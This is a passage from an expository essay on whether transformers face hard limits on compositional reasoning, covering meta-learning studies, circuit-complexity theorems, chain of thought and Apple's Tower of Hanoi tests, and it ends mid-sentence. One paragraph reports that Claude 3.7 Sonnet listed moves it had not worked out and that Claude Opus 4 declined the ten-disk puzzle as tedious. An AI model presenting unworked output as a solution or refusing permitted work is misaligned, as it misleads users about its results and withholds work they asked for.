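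Twenty-five people did the same kind of task. The meanings were rows of coloured circles. In one version, "dax" meant red, "wif" green and "lug" blue, while three other words were functions:

- "fep" repeats the preceding colour three times, so "dax fep" is red red red
- "blicket" puts the colour after it between two copies of the colour before it, so "wif blicket dax" is green red green
- "kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after it, so "dax kiki lug" is blue red

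"Wif blicket dax kiki lug" is therefore blue green red green. After seeing 14 examples, people answered new phrases exactly right 80.7% of the time. The transformer averaged 82.4% when its answers were sampled at random from its output probabilities. On answers longer than any in the examples, people scored 72.5% and the transformer 77.8%. When the transformer always gave its most probable answer, its best training run got every answer right.

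The two averages are close partly because of how the model was trained. Lake and Baroni wanted to model human mistakes as well as successes, so they mixed typical human errors into the training answers at about the rate people made them. The perfect score is better evidence of ability than the match with people.

Meta-learning also solved SCAN's "jump" test, cutting a transformer's error rate on the combinations from 99.27% to 0.22%. During training, the team kept changing which word had which meaning, so the network had to work out meanings from the examples it received. But the error rate was still 100% on SCAN's test with longer action sequences and on three kinds of new sentence structure in a second benchmark, COGS.

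### Did the training supply the skill?

Critics object that the transformer had already practised what it was tested on. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) compared the training episodes with the 200 that Lake and Baroni had set aside for validation. Apart from the choice of words and colours, 179 of the 200 used a combination of function rules that also occurred in training. The network could have memorised these combinations and learned only to fill in the labels. It also made mistakes that a systematic learner should not make. It got only 41% right in its worst episode, and it confused a word meaning "twice" with one meaning "thrice".

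Goodale and Mascarenhas changed the rules themselves. In training, every rule produced between two and eight circles. The network could then learn a new word for repeating a colour any number of times in that range, though less reliably for the higher numbers. It could not learn one for repeating a colour nine times, or for producing it just once, which is Marcus's identity function again. The network may have failed at nine because the output was too long, but when they retrained it without any rules that produced four circles, it couldn't reliably handle four either, although it had practised with both shorter and longer outputs.

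They also tested the network on 100 new phrases under the original rules, with every assignment of words to colours. The network was always right on 51 of the phrases and always wrong on 25. For one phrase, accuracy was 62% when the new colour was green and 16% when it was yellow. A network that treated colours as interchangeable symbols would be equally accurate with both.

The objection that the skill came from training is weak on its own. The people in the experiment had not practiced this task, but they had decades of practice with language, and Lake and Baroni suggest that children may also get better at combining words through experience. A claim that standard transformers cannot learn to use a new word in combinations is false, regardless of how they acquired the skill. The more serious objection is that the skill was narrow. Lake and Baroni say that the method works when a new episode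 resembles those in training, and that meta-learning alone will not enable a standard network to generalize beyond such episodes. These studies did not test people on the 100 new phrases, so we can only guess how far people would outdo the network on them.

The answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn is also incomplete. Meta-learning is a candidate for the mechanism they asked for, since it rewards a network for treating related phrases alike, but so far it has not reliably produced systematic networks.

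### Large language models

Large language models are trained on far more varied combinations than any invented language provides, but GPT-4 was still not good at the coloured-circle task. Goodale and Mascarenhas cite a score of 58% from the supplement to the 2023 study. On SCAN, performance depended heavily on the prompt. Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google reported in 2022 that an OpenAI model scored at least 99% on every split, including the one with longer sequences, when it was given 14 worked examples of how to break a command into smaller ones and solve those in turn. With ordinary chain-of-thought prompting it scored 16%. The result shows that a transformer that writes out its steps can pass a test that recurrent networks failed badly. It does not prove a general skill, because the prompt supplied the method of decomposition and SCAN had been public for years.

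Syllogisms test recombination in reasoning. A syllogism draws a conclusion from two premises, as in "all A are B, all B are C, therefore all A are C", and its validity depends only on its form. Each of the three statements has one of four types (all, some, no, some are not), and the terms in each premise can come in either order, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 256 forms, of which only 24 are valid.

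Dong, Jamnik and Liò (2026), in *Data-driven Machine Learning Cannot Reach Symbolic-level Logical Reasoning*, gave all 256 to GPT-5 in four wordings, from ordinary words to long random strings. GPT-5 made the right decision in 98.0% to 100% of cases, depending on the wording. When they also required a correct explanation, its scores fell to between 90.2% and 93.4%. With random strings, every decision was right but 25 explanations were wrong. They cite an earlier test in which GPT-3.5's best score for decision and explanation together was 46.9%.

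Their second system, Euler Net, is an image network that receives premises as pictures of overlapping circles. It had scored 99.8% on test pictures like those in its training set, but it scored only 56.0% on randomly placed circles. After 19 rounds of extra training on its own mistakes, it reached 97.8%.

### From "did not" to "cannot"

These results show real failures, but also large gains. Dong and colleagues need further arguments to conclude from them that neural networks cannot recombine known parts, and none of those arguments works.

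One argument concerns softmax, the function that turns a transformer's scores into probabilities that add up to 1. From "all A are B" and "all B are C", both "all A are C" and "some A are C" follow (on Aristotle's assumption that there are some As). A model completing the sentence "therefore, … A are C" cannot give both "all" and "some" a probability of 1. This is true, but the probability that a word comes next is not the model's confidence that a conclusion is valid. When asked about each conclusion separately, the model can answer "yes" with a probability close to 1 both times. The experiment with GPT-5 asked the model to judge individual syllogisms in this way.

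A network can keep learning after it reaches 100% accuracy, contrary to the claim that perfect accuracy ends learning and so a system that gives right answers for wrong reasons can never improve. Training lowers the loss, not the number of wrong answers. The usual loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct answer. If p is 0.9 on every example, the network has perfect accuracy but a loss of about 0.105, so the gradient continues to change its weights. In 2022, researchers at OpenAI described small networks that learned to solve new problems only long after they had reached 100% accuracy on their training examples. Developers can also reward correct explanations, not just correct decisions.

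Dong and colleagues also argue that training data cannot distinguish all 24 valid forms of syllogism. This is true for Euler Net, because "some A are B" fits several different pictures of circles. The problem comes from encoding premises as pictures, and it doesn't arise when they are written as sentences.

Their last argument is that no training set can cover every unintended input. They taught Euler Net to reject pictures with a missing circle, then showed it half circles, which it sometimes completed and sometimes ignored. They argue that training on half circles would only move the problem to three-quarter circles, and so on. But a learner that generalises does not need to see every case, and the difficulty here is deciding what counts as a circle. A logic program that had to read its premises from the same pictures would face the same difficulty.

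Another reason to doubt any representation barrier is that once a network has identified a syllogism's form, it only needs to look up the answer in a table of 256 entries, which even a small network can store. The network must still recognise the form in any wording, and GPT-5's scores suggest that the difficulty is largely in doing so reliably.

The paper's abstract makes a milder claim than its title, that more data and training time alone "cannot ensure" symbolic-level reasoning. This is correct, since no finite number of right answers guarantees that the next will be right. The same is true of a hand-written program that people have only tested on examples. But someone can read the program's rules and prove that they are right, which nobody can yet do for a model like GPT-5.

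## What a fixed number of layers can compute

Dong and colleagues tried to infer "cannot" from "did not" without a proof, but proofs exist for a narrower claim. A transformer passes its input through the same number of layers whether the input has ten tokens or a million. Yet some problems seem to need more sequential steps as they get longer. A transformer that has to answer such a problem without writing out intermediate steps faces a representation barrier. This is the best-founded barrier claim about today's language models, and chain of thought is the usual way around it.

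### Circuits and their depth

The proofs compare transformers with Boolean circuits. A circuit is a loop-free network of gates, each of which takes in bits and outputs one bit. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a majority gate if more than half are. A NOT gate reverses its single input. The size of a circuit is its number of gates. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which is how long the circuit takes if all the gates on a level work at once.

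A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a problem whose inputs can have any length n needs a family of circuits, one for each n. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) considers only families that a single simple program can generate. Without that condition, someone could wire the right answers into each circuit, and the family could "solve" problems that no computer can.

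Four classes of problems matter here, and each contains the one before it:

- AC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates. The AND and OR gates can have any number of inputs, and the number of gates may grow only polynomially with n.
- TC⁰ adds majority gates, which make it possible to count.
- NC¹ contains the problems that circuits can solve when each gate has at most two inputs and the depth grows in proportion to log n. Doubling the length of the input then adds only a fixed number of levels.
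- P contains the problems that an ordinary program can solve in a number of steps that grows polynomially with n.

AC⁰ is strictly smaller than TC⁰, because no AC⁰ circuit family can compute majority. Nobody has proved that any of the later classes is larger than the one before it. As Kolaitis and Sengupta note, it is not even known whether TC⁰ equals P.

### Why a single pass stays shallow

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer that answers immediately after reading its input can solve only problems in TC⁰. They assume that each number inside the transformer has at most c·log₂ n bits, for some constant c.

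Most of the arithmetic in a transformer layer combines a few short numbers. A number of c·log₂ n bits can take only nᶜ values, so a circuit with a few levels and polynomially many gates can include an entry for each value, like a lookup table. Self-attention is harder because it averages over all n tokens, but majority gates can add n short numbers in constant depth. Each layer therefore needs only a fixed number of circuit levels, and so does a transformer with a fixed number of layers.

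The theorem's assumption about precision is mild. Eleven bits are enough to number the 2,048 tokens that GPT-3 could read, and real models use 16 or 32 bits per number. Since the number of bits doesn't grow with the input, real models are, if anything, weaker than the ones in the theorem. With a fixed number of bits, a transformer cannot average evenly over a very long input, and it can solve only problems in the smaller class AC⁰. Earlier proofs that transformers can carry out any computation assumed infinitely precise numbers, which no machine has.

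Merrill and Sabharwal trace the limit to parallelism, the design feature that made transformers successful. A transformer processes all its input tokens in parallel, so it trains efficiently on huge amounts of text. Problems in TC⁰ are the ones that enough parallel processors can solve in constant time. Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that any design as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits.

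The theorem doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture, but most of its consequences do. If TC⁰ is smaller than P, a transformer answering in one pass cannot solve every system of linear equations, or decide for every grammar and sentence whether the grammar generates the sentence. An exception involves the permanent of a matrix, which is the sum of the products from every way of choosing one entry in each row and column. Merrill and Sabharwal cite a proof that the permanent lies outside a stricter version of TC⁰, in which the circuits must be even easier to generate. Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers*, report that transformers fit within that stricter version too. So a transformer provably cannot compute the permanent in one pass, though computer scientists don't expect any ordinary program to compute it quickly either.

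### Five cups and a long list of swaps

Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row, and someone swaps two of them at a time. Given the list of swaps, a model has to work out where each cup ends up. Tracking the pieces through a chess game or the variables through a program is a similar task.

A circuit can track the cups quickly by combining the swaps in neighbouring pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on. This works because two successive swaps amount to a single rearrangement of the five cups. A thousand swaps take ten rounds and a million take twenty. Five cups have only 120 possible arrangements, so each combination is a small lookup, and the whole task is in NC¹. But the number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, while a transformer's number of layers is fixed.

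A theorem that David Barrington proved in 1986 is the main reason to doubt that some cleverer method needs only a constant number of rounds. It shows that tracking rearrangements of five items is NC¹-complete, as *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) explains. Any method that solves this problem can therefore solve every other problem in NC¹ with little extra work.

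Barrington's proof turns a circuit into a list of shuffles. Take an AND gate with inputs x and y, and two shuffles a and b that each move all five cups round in a cycle. The list for the gate is:

1. do a if x is 1
2. do b if y is 1
3. undo a if x is 1
4. undo b if y is 1

If x is 0, only b and its reversal remain, so the cups end up where they started. The same happens if y is 0. If both are 1, the cups end up rearranged, because doing a before b differs from doing b before a. With five cups, some choices of a and b make the result another cycle of all five, which can serve as an input to the next gate. With four cups or fewer, nesting the trick a few times always returns every cup to its starting place.

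Each level of gates makes the list four times longer, so a circuit of depth log₂ n gives a list of about n² shuffles. That is still polynomial, and each shuffle takes at most four swaps. If a TC⁰ family could track the cups, it could therefore evaluate any circuit in NC¹, and the two classes would be equal. Most complexity theorists believe the classes differ, but no one has proved it.

The task becomes easy if the model can write one line per swap:

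- start: A B C D E
- swap places 1 and 3: C B A D E
- swap places 2 and 5: C E A D B
- swap places 1 and 2: E C A D B

The model needs only the previous line and the next swap to write each line, however long the list is. Writing out the intermediate lines therefore lets it carry out steps that would otherwise require more layers.

Meaningless text would not do the same job, even though strings of dots replaced readable steps in the New York University experiment. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) studies transformers that receive polynomially many filler symbols along with the input. If their precision grows at least logarithmically with the input length n, these transformers can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰. The filler lets the transformer do more calculations in parallel, but not more steps in sequence. Running the same layers repeatedly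 does add sequential steps, and with a number of repetitions proportional to log n, a padded transformer can solve every problem in NC¹, including the cups problem.

### Barriers that need no conjecture

Michael Hahn proved in 2020 that no transformer with hard attention can compute parity for inputs of every length. With hard attention, each attention head takes its information only from the highest-scoring token, so the output may not depend on some of the bits, while parity depends on all of them. The proof doesn't rely on unproven assumptions, but language models use soft attention, which takes a weighted average over many tokens.

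Hahn extended the result to soft attention under extra smoothness assumptions. Flipping one bit out of n changes an equally weighted average by only about 1/n. If the rest of the network doesn't amplify small differences, its outputs for inputs with an odd or even number of 1s therefore become harder to tell apart as n grows. A network that does amplify them can compute parity. One layer averages the bits to get k/n, where k is the number of 1s. A later layer finds the token at position k and checks whether its position number is odd or even.

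Huang and colleagues accordingly list parity among the tasks that a transformer with logarithmic precision can solve without writing any intermediate steps. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, overstates Hahn's result by citing it as proof that transformers cannot compute parity at any scale.

Binghui Peng and colleagues studied function composition, in which the answer to one question determines the next question. Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* gives the example of working out when Frédéric Chopin's father was born from who his father was and when that man was born. Peng and colleagues proved that a single-layer transformer cannot do this reliably if it has fewer parameters than the size of the domain, roughly the amount of information in the possible questions.

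This is because a single layer of self-attention brings information about fathers and about birth dates to the final token at the same time, so which date it fetches can't yet depend on who the father is. To answer correctly, the final token would have to receive all the dates, and it can hold only a limited number of bits.

That proof is unconditional, but modern models have dozens of layers. Peng's team first extended it to deeper transformers with the help of a conjecture. Then, in December 2024, Lijie Chen, Peng and Hongxun Wu posted a proof that needs none. As Kurtulush restates it, a transformer with L layers cannot compose L functions in sequence if

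H·d·p ≤ n^(1/16ᴸ),

where H is the number of attention heads in a layer, d the size of each head, p the number of bits per number and n the length of the prompt. The proof applies to decoders, the design of today's chatbots, in which each token receives information only from itself and earlier tokens. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain that a similar proof for transformers without this restriction would be a breakthrough in circuit theory.

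This theorem applies only to prompts far longer than anyone could write. For Qwen-2.5-7B, a 28-layer model with H·d·p = 57,344, Kurtulush calculates that the number of tokens in the prompt would have to be more than 10³⁴ digits long. Even a two-layer model with the same heads would need a prompt of about 10¹²¹⁸ tokens.

Quanta Magazine concludes that some compositional problems "will always be beyond the ability of transformer-based LLMs". This doesn't follow if "LLMs" includes models that write out their working. A model that first writes "Nicolas Chopin" then only has to look up a date. Chen, Peng and Wu also use their theorem to prove that chain of thought gives an advantage.

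### What written steps add

How much chain of thought helps depends on how many steps the model may write. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, analyzed different rates at which the number of steps can grow with input length. The table also includes a tighter result that Kolaitis and Sengupta report for logarithmically many steps.

| Steps written for an input of length n | What the transformer can solve | Example |
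|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ | Parity |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ | No known problem that needs them |
| About n | Everything a machine with a fixed, finite memory can do in one reading | Tracking the five cups |
| About n² | Also whether a directed graph has a path between two points | Finding out whether a route exists through one-way streets |
| Any polynomial number | Exactly the problems in P | Solving linear equations |

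The proof shows how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a long tape. Each written token records one step of the machine, including the symbol it wrote and whether it moved left or right. The difficulty is that the transformer has no tape. To find out which symbol the machine should read next, it:

1. adds up all the past moves to get the current position on the tape
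2. finds the last step at which the machine was in that position
3. retrieves the symbol written there

A transformer can imitate a machine that takes t steps by writing about t tokens. An ordinary program can imitate a transformer that writes t tokens on an input of length n in roughly t² + n² steps, because each new token requires attention to all earlier ones. Transformers that write a polynomial number of tokens can therefore solve exactly the problems in P, those solvable in polynomial time.

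Merrill and Sabharwal's construction assumes an idealised form of attention and a slightly generalised form of layer normalisation, the rescaling of numbers between layers. Those assumptions may matter less than they seem to. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof that transformers with ordinary soft attention and logarithmic precision can simulate any Turing machine if there is no limit on the number of tokens they can write.

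A cap on the length of a model's working is still a provable representation barrier. In *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved that whenever the cap is at least n steps, raising it to a slightly higher power lets transformers solve strictly more problems. For example, transformers can solve more problems with n¹·⁰¹ steps than with any fixed multiple of n. The proof needs no unproved conjecture. It builds on the time hierarchy theorem, a classical result that ordinary programs can also solve more problems when they have more time.

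But every computer program faces this barrier. With enough written steps, a transformer can in principle solve whatever an ordinary program can solve in polynomial time, so under these theorems transformers differ from conventional software only in how much computation they need. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that running a large model a polynomial number of times will often be impractical.

### GPT-4 and multiplication in 2023

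Before most of these theorems appeared, Nouha Dziri of the Allen Institute for AI and her colleagues tested language models on problems with many dependent steps. According to Quanta Magazine, GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time in early 2023, and two four-digit numbers only 4% of the time. The team also gave it logic puzzles about who lives in which house. It solved all of those with two houses and two attributes per house, 10% of those with four of each, and none with five.

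Dziri's team trained GPT-3 further on 1.8 million multiplication problems to find out whether more practice would help. The model did very well on new problems of the sizes it had practised, which included three-digit by three-digit and two-digit by four-digit multiplication. But when it had to multiply a four-digit number by a three-digit one, it was right only 2% of the time. The team concluded that the model had not learned the underlying procedure.

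That conclusion seems right for those models, but the depth theorems don't explain the failure. Multiplication, division and sorting are all in TC⁰, so the TC⁰ bound doesn't rule out a transformer multiplying in one pass. Yuan and colleagues say that a fixed-depth transformer can't even do multi-digit addition without intermediate steps, but that can't follow from the TC⁰ bound, because addition is easier than multiplication.

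The evidence points to a learnability barrier instead. Bai and colleagues got a two-layer transformer to learn four-digit multiplication perfectly by changing its training. Quanta Magazine describes a small change in presentation that helped with addition. Tom Goldstein's team at the University of Maryland gave a transformer extra information about each digit's position. After training on numbers of up to 20 digits, it added 100-digit numbers with 98% accuracy, compared with about 3% without the extra information.

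Later models have also beaten the benchmark scores that writers cite as signs of a lasting limit. Yuan and colleagues point to FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which the best score at the time was GPT-5.2 Pro's 29.2%. In September 2026, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the set. Reasoning models write out many steps before they answer, so their success is consistent with the theorems about a single pass.

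### When written steps help in practice

If a shortage of sequential steps limits models, chain of thought should help most on problems that need many steps. Kurtulush tested this on three fairly small models from 2024, two Qwen and one Llama. Each model answered the same questions both directly (within 32 or 64 tokens in most tests) and after writing up to 2,048 tokens of working.

Written working raised accuracy by 54 to 68 percentage points on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles, the gain was at most 4.6 points. Kurtulush had predicted that working would lower the scores on these two tests, but it did not.

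The gain also grew with the number of steps a problem needed. These are the results for the largest model, Qwen-2.5-32B, on the word problems in GSM8K:

| Calculation steps in the problem | Correct when answering directly | Correct with written working |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.2% | 97.9% |
| 2 to 3 | 53.8% | 94.8% |
| 4 to 6 | 18.0% | 91.5% |
| 7 or more | 7.1% | 92.9% |

The last row covers only 14 problems, but the trend is clear without it. Memorised answers don't seem to explain the gap between the columns, because the largest model still gained about 60 points from written working when Kurtulush changed the names and numbers in the problems.

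Kurtulush cites a 2025 meta-analysis of more than 100 papers, in which Sprague and colleagues similarly found that chain of thought helped mainly with mathematics and symbolic reasoning. On MMLU, 95% of the total gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response.

Programming fits the pattern less well. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, writing an explanation first raised the largest model's score by 23.2 points. But it lowered the smaller Qwen model's score by 28.7 points, and Kurtulush has no explanation for the drop.

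These experiments agree with the idea behind the theorems but do not test the theorems. Kurtulush labels GSM8K and MATH "P-complete", a term for the hardest problems in P, but that term applies only to problems whose inputs can grow without limit. A school problem with eight steps is well within what a circuit of fixed depth can compute. The low scores for direct answers therefore reflect what these models learned to do in one pass, which was much less than their layers allow in principle. Writing out the working also gave the models more computation of every kind, not only more steps in sequence. Comparing it with an equal length of meaningless filler would help separate the effect of the sequential steps from that of the other added computation.

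### What the theorems leave open

The theorems about fixed depth are asymptotic: they apply only once the input is long enough, and most don't specify how long that is. Merrill and Sabharwal accept that a transformer may easily solve small cases of a problem outside TC⁰. If a transformer tracking the cups could combine pairs of rearrangements, one round per layer, 20 layers would be enough for a million swaps, and Qwen-2.5-32B has 64. Training might not find that method, but the theorem doesn't rule it out.

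They are also worst-case results. A problem counts as unsolved if the transformer gets even one input wrong at some length, so a model could be right nearly every time without contradicting the theorem. These results matter more to someone who wants a guarantee than to someone asking whether a model could do a skilled person's job, since people make mistakes too.

The unproved conjectures are a smaller worry. If TC⁰ equaled NC¹, the cups example would no longer show a difference between shallow circuits and deeper ones. Few complexity theorists expect this, and it would overturn much else they believe about parallel computation.

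The largest gap is between what a transformer can represent and what it learns. Haotian Ye, who helped prove that transformers can solve more problems with chain of thought, warned in Quanta Magazine that real models may still not solve them, because that depends on their training. A model that writes thousands of steps can also go wrong at any of them.

Some of this gap has closed for the cups. Huang and colleagues proved that gradient descent can teach a one-layer transformer to track such rearrangements by writing out its steps. But after training on short lists, it can handle lists only a constant factor longer. On a simpler task, similar to turning a dial with six positions, it can handle much longer lists.

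The difference comes from how many moves have the same effect. Only one turn takes the dial from one given position to another, but 24 of the 120 ways to rearrange five cups take a cup from one given place to another. This ambiguity spreads the transformer's attention over irrelevant parts of the text, and the problem gets worse as the text grows.

Huang and colleagues also found a remedy. The transformer solves problems of one length, trains on its own written solutions, and can then solve problems twice as long. They proved that repeating this lets it solve longer and longer problems, up to the maximum length their set-up allows. The proof covers a one-layer transformer on an artificial task, and nobody has proved anything comparable for a large language model trained on ordinary text.

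## The Tower of Hanoi test of reasoning models

Written steps get a transformer past the limits of its fixed depth only if the model writes them correctly. In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested how long reasoning models can keep writing correct steps. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, they used puzzles that they could make longer without changing the rules. As the puzzles grew, the models' accuracy fell to zero. They concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

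### Four puzzles of adjustable length

The Tower of Hanoi is the best known of the puzzles. It has three pegs, with n disks of different sizes stacked on the first, the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The player must move the n − 1 smaller disks to the middle peg before moving the largest, then move them all again to put them back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves needed and adds one, so n disks take at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

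| Puzzle | Task | Moves needed | Accuracy near zero from about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks to another peg | 2ⁿ − 1 | 8 or 9 disks (255 or 511 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers on a line with one empty space | (n + 1)² − 1 | 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents across a river, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 for 3 pairs | 3 pairs |
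| Blocks World | Restack n blocks in a given order | Roughly proportional to n | 30 blocks |

Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without long written reasoning, and also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. They collected 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size. Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens, and none of the models could use tools. A simulator checked every move, and an attempt failed if it included an illegal move.

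Standard models did as well as reasoning models, or better, on small puzzles. Reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and both kinds failed completely on large ones. The reasoning models wrote less reasoning as the puzzles neared the size at which they failed, although most had plenty of tokens left. The models still failed at about the same size when the prompt included an algorithm for solving the puzzle.

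### Marcus's case

Marcus, in Communications of the ACM, called the paper "pretty devastating" to language models. He thought it supported his old claim that networks break down outside the range of their training data, and extended that claim to reasoning models. He wrote that a bright and patient seven-year-old can learn the Tower of Hanoi with practice, and that Herbert Simon solved it with an AI program in 1957. Claude got less than 80% right with seven disks and almost nothing right with eight. Marcus also warned that people may see a model solve the four-disk puzzle and wrongly conclude that it has a general solution.

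He conceded that many people would also fail with eight disks. But he answered that people invented computers to do such tedious work reliably, and that general AI should combine human adaptability with a computer's reliability. Iman Mirzadeh, one of the paper's two lead authors, told him that their argument did not depend on holding models to a higher standard than people. Mirzadeh's main point was that the models failed even when they had the algorithm and only had to follow it.

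The algorithms the models received were less helpful than this suggests. For the Tower of Hanoi, the prompt gave a recursive procedure, which calls itself on smaller and smaller stacks. To carry it out by hand, a model has to keep track of unfinished calls. For Checker Jumping, the prompt described a search that tries moves and backs up when they lead nowhere. The model still has to do all the searching, so the test can't separate the ability to find a solution from the ability to carry one out.

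### What the models wrote

Chan re-ran the Tower of Hanoi test and read the models' answers. With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically wrote that doing the task by hand would take too many tokens. It then gave the correct algorithm and a wrong list of moves that it had not worked out. The newer Claude Opus 4 often refused to try, and called the ten-disk puzzle "extremely tedious and error prone". This gives a simple reason for the drop in written reasoning, which Shojaee and colleagues took as a sign of a fundamental limit.

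In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) calculated the effect of the token limit. A move takes about 10 tokens, so 12 disks need about 41,000 tokens and 13 need about 82,000, which is over the limit of 64,000. The original tests therefore included puzzles too large for any model to pass. But eight disks need only about 2,600 tokens, well under the limit. Lawsen argued that the models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write. That may be true of some attempts, but it is hard to test from the answers alone.

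In response, Shojaee and colleagues revised their paper to remove the puzzles with more than 12 disks. They also pointed out that the first wrong move usually came early, at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks and within about the first 100 of 1,023 with ten, so the models had not run out of space. But this doesn't refute Chan's explanation, because a model that lists moves without working them out will probably also go wrong early. His explanation is weaker at eight disks, where he did not report the same behaviour.

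Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) replicated the test in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. To limit the length of each answer, they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling from four disks. They made mostly legal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal. The length of the answers therefore explains only part of the failure.

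### The crossings that nobody could make

River Crossing had a more basic flaw, because some of its puzzles were impossible. Apple used a three-person boat for puzzles with more than three pairs, but no solution exists with that boat for six or more pairs. Apple counted the models' answers to these puzzles as failures.

The revised version leaves them out. Shojaee and colleagues reply that their conclusion stands, because most models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings. They suggest the models had rarely seen such puzzles in training. Chan easily found solutions to the three-pair puzzle online, including on Wikipedia, under its older names of "jealous husbands" and "missionaries and cannibals". The models seemed to do much better when he used those names. He considers this the best evidence for Apple's side, since the performance of a model that reasoned from the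 rules wouldn't depend on what the puzzle was called.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable river crossings. Gemini reliably took 100 pairs across in a boat for four, which requires about 200 moves, but had the most trouble with four or five pairs in a boat for three. A boat for four makes the puzzle easy because two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back, over and over, without separating any actor from their agent. A boat for three allows far fewer safe moves, and the model has to search for them. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of difficulty. Lawsen made the same point about the Tower of Hanoi, where a simple rule gives each next move.

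### Writing a program instead

Chan wrote that he could not list 1,023 moves without a mistake either, and would write a script instead. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. The models were very accurate and used fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics.

Shojaee and colleagues had deliberately ruled out programs. They compare the test to a maths exam in which students must integrate by hand, because the teacher already knows the answer and wants to find out whether they understand the method. They also note that standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so a model could reproduce one without understanding it.

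That objection seems right about Lawsen's test, because writing a well-known program is weak evidence of reasoning. But the exam comparison only works for claims about a model on its own. Predictions about what AI systems will be able to do have to include the code interpreters that developers routinely attach to them. A model with a code interpreter would fit Marcus's own ideal of adaptability combined with reliable computation, although he says that models don't write code reliably enough to achieve it.

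### Do errors multiply?

According to an older argument, long solutions must fail. The AI researcher Yann LeCun presented it in 2023 on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed", where "autoregressive" means writing one token at a time. If a model gets each step right with probability p, it gets n steps in a row right with probability pⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows.

For the ten-disk puzzle n is 1,023, and the result depends heavily on p:

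- if p = 0.99, the chance of a perfect solution is about 0.003%
- if p = 0.999, it is about 36%
- if p = 0.9999, it is about 90%

So even if the argument is right, it sets no fixed limit. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the number of steps H that a model completes with probability s:

H = ln s / ln p.

If a model gets each step right with probability p, the task length H at which it has a 50% chance of success is about 69 steps at p = 0.99, 693 at p = 0.999 and 6,931 at p = 0.9999. Each of these tenfold cuts in the error rate makes the achievable task about ten times longer but raises single-step accuracy by less than one percentage point.

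The formula assumes that every step has the same chance of success, whatever happened before, and that the model never corrects a mistake. Apple's results don't fit the first assumption. If the error rate were constant, the first mistake would come at roughly the same move with 10 disks as with 12. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12.

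The formula is also a poor explanation for failures on very short tasks. In *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models*, Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on the same four puzzles. Their best network solved the Tower of Hanoi with one disk but never with more, which they attribute partly to errors multiplying over successive moves. But two disks take only three moves, and a network that got each move right 99% of the time would get all three right in 97% of attempts. Their evidence also doesn't support their claim that such a network cannot represent the solution, because the network had only about 33 Hanoi puzzles to learn from.

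Sinha and colleagues measured how models' error rates change during a long task. They gave models a list of words, each with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task required no planning, and nearly all the models got the first turn right. Yet when Qwen3-32B, the best model in the main comparison, answered without written reasoning, its chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns.

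The model's accuracy on individual turns also fell. To find out why, the team replaced its earlier answers with a mixture of right and wrong ones. The more wrong answers they included, the more mistakes the model made later. Larger models had the same weakness, so they did worse than LeCun's formula implies. But Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

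Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 managed no more than a handful, while its reasoning counterpart, R1, managed over 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. Adding numbers is easier than most long problems, partly because the order doesn't matter, and the team accepts that success on this task doesn't guarantee success on real ones.

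### A million moves without a mistake

Checking removes the second assumption. Suppose a program asks a model for each move several times and accepts an answer once it has k more votes than any other. If the model is right with probability p and the only alternative is one particular wrong answer, the vote picks the right move with probability

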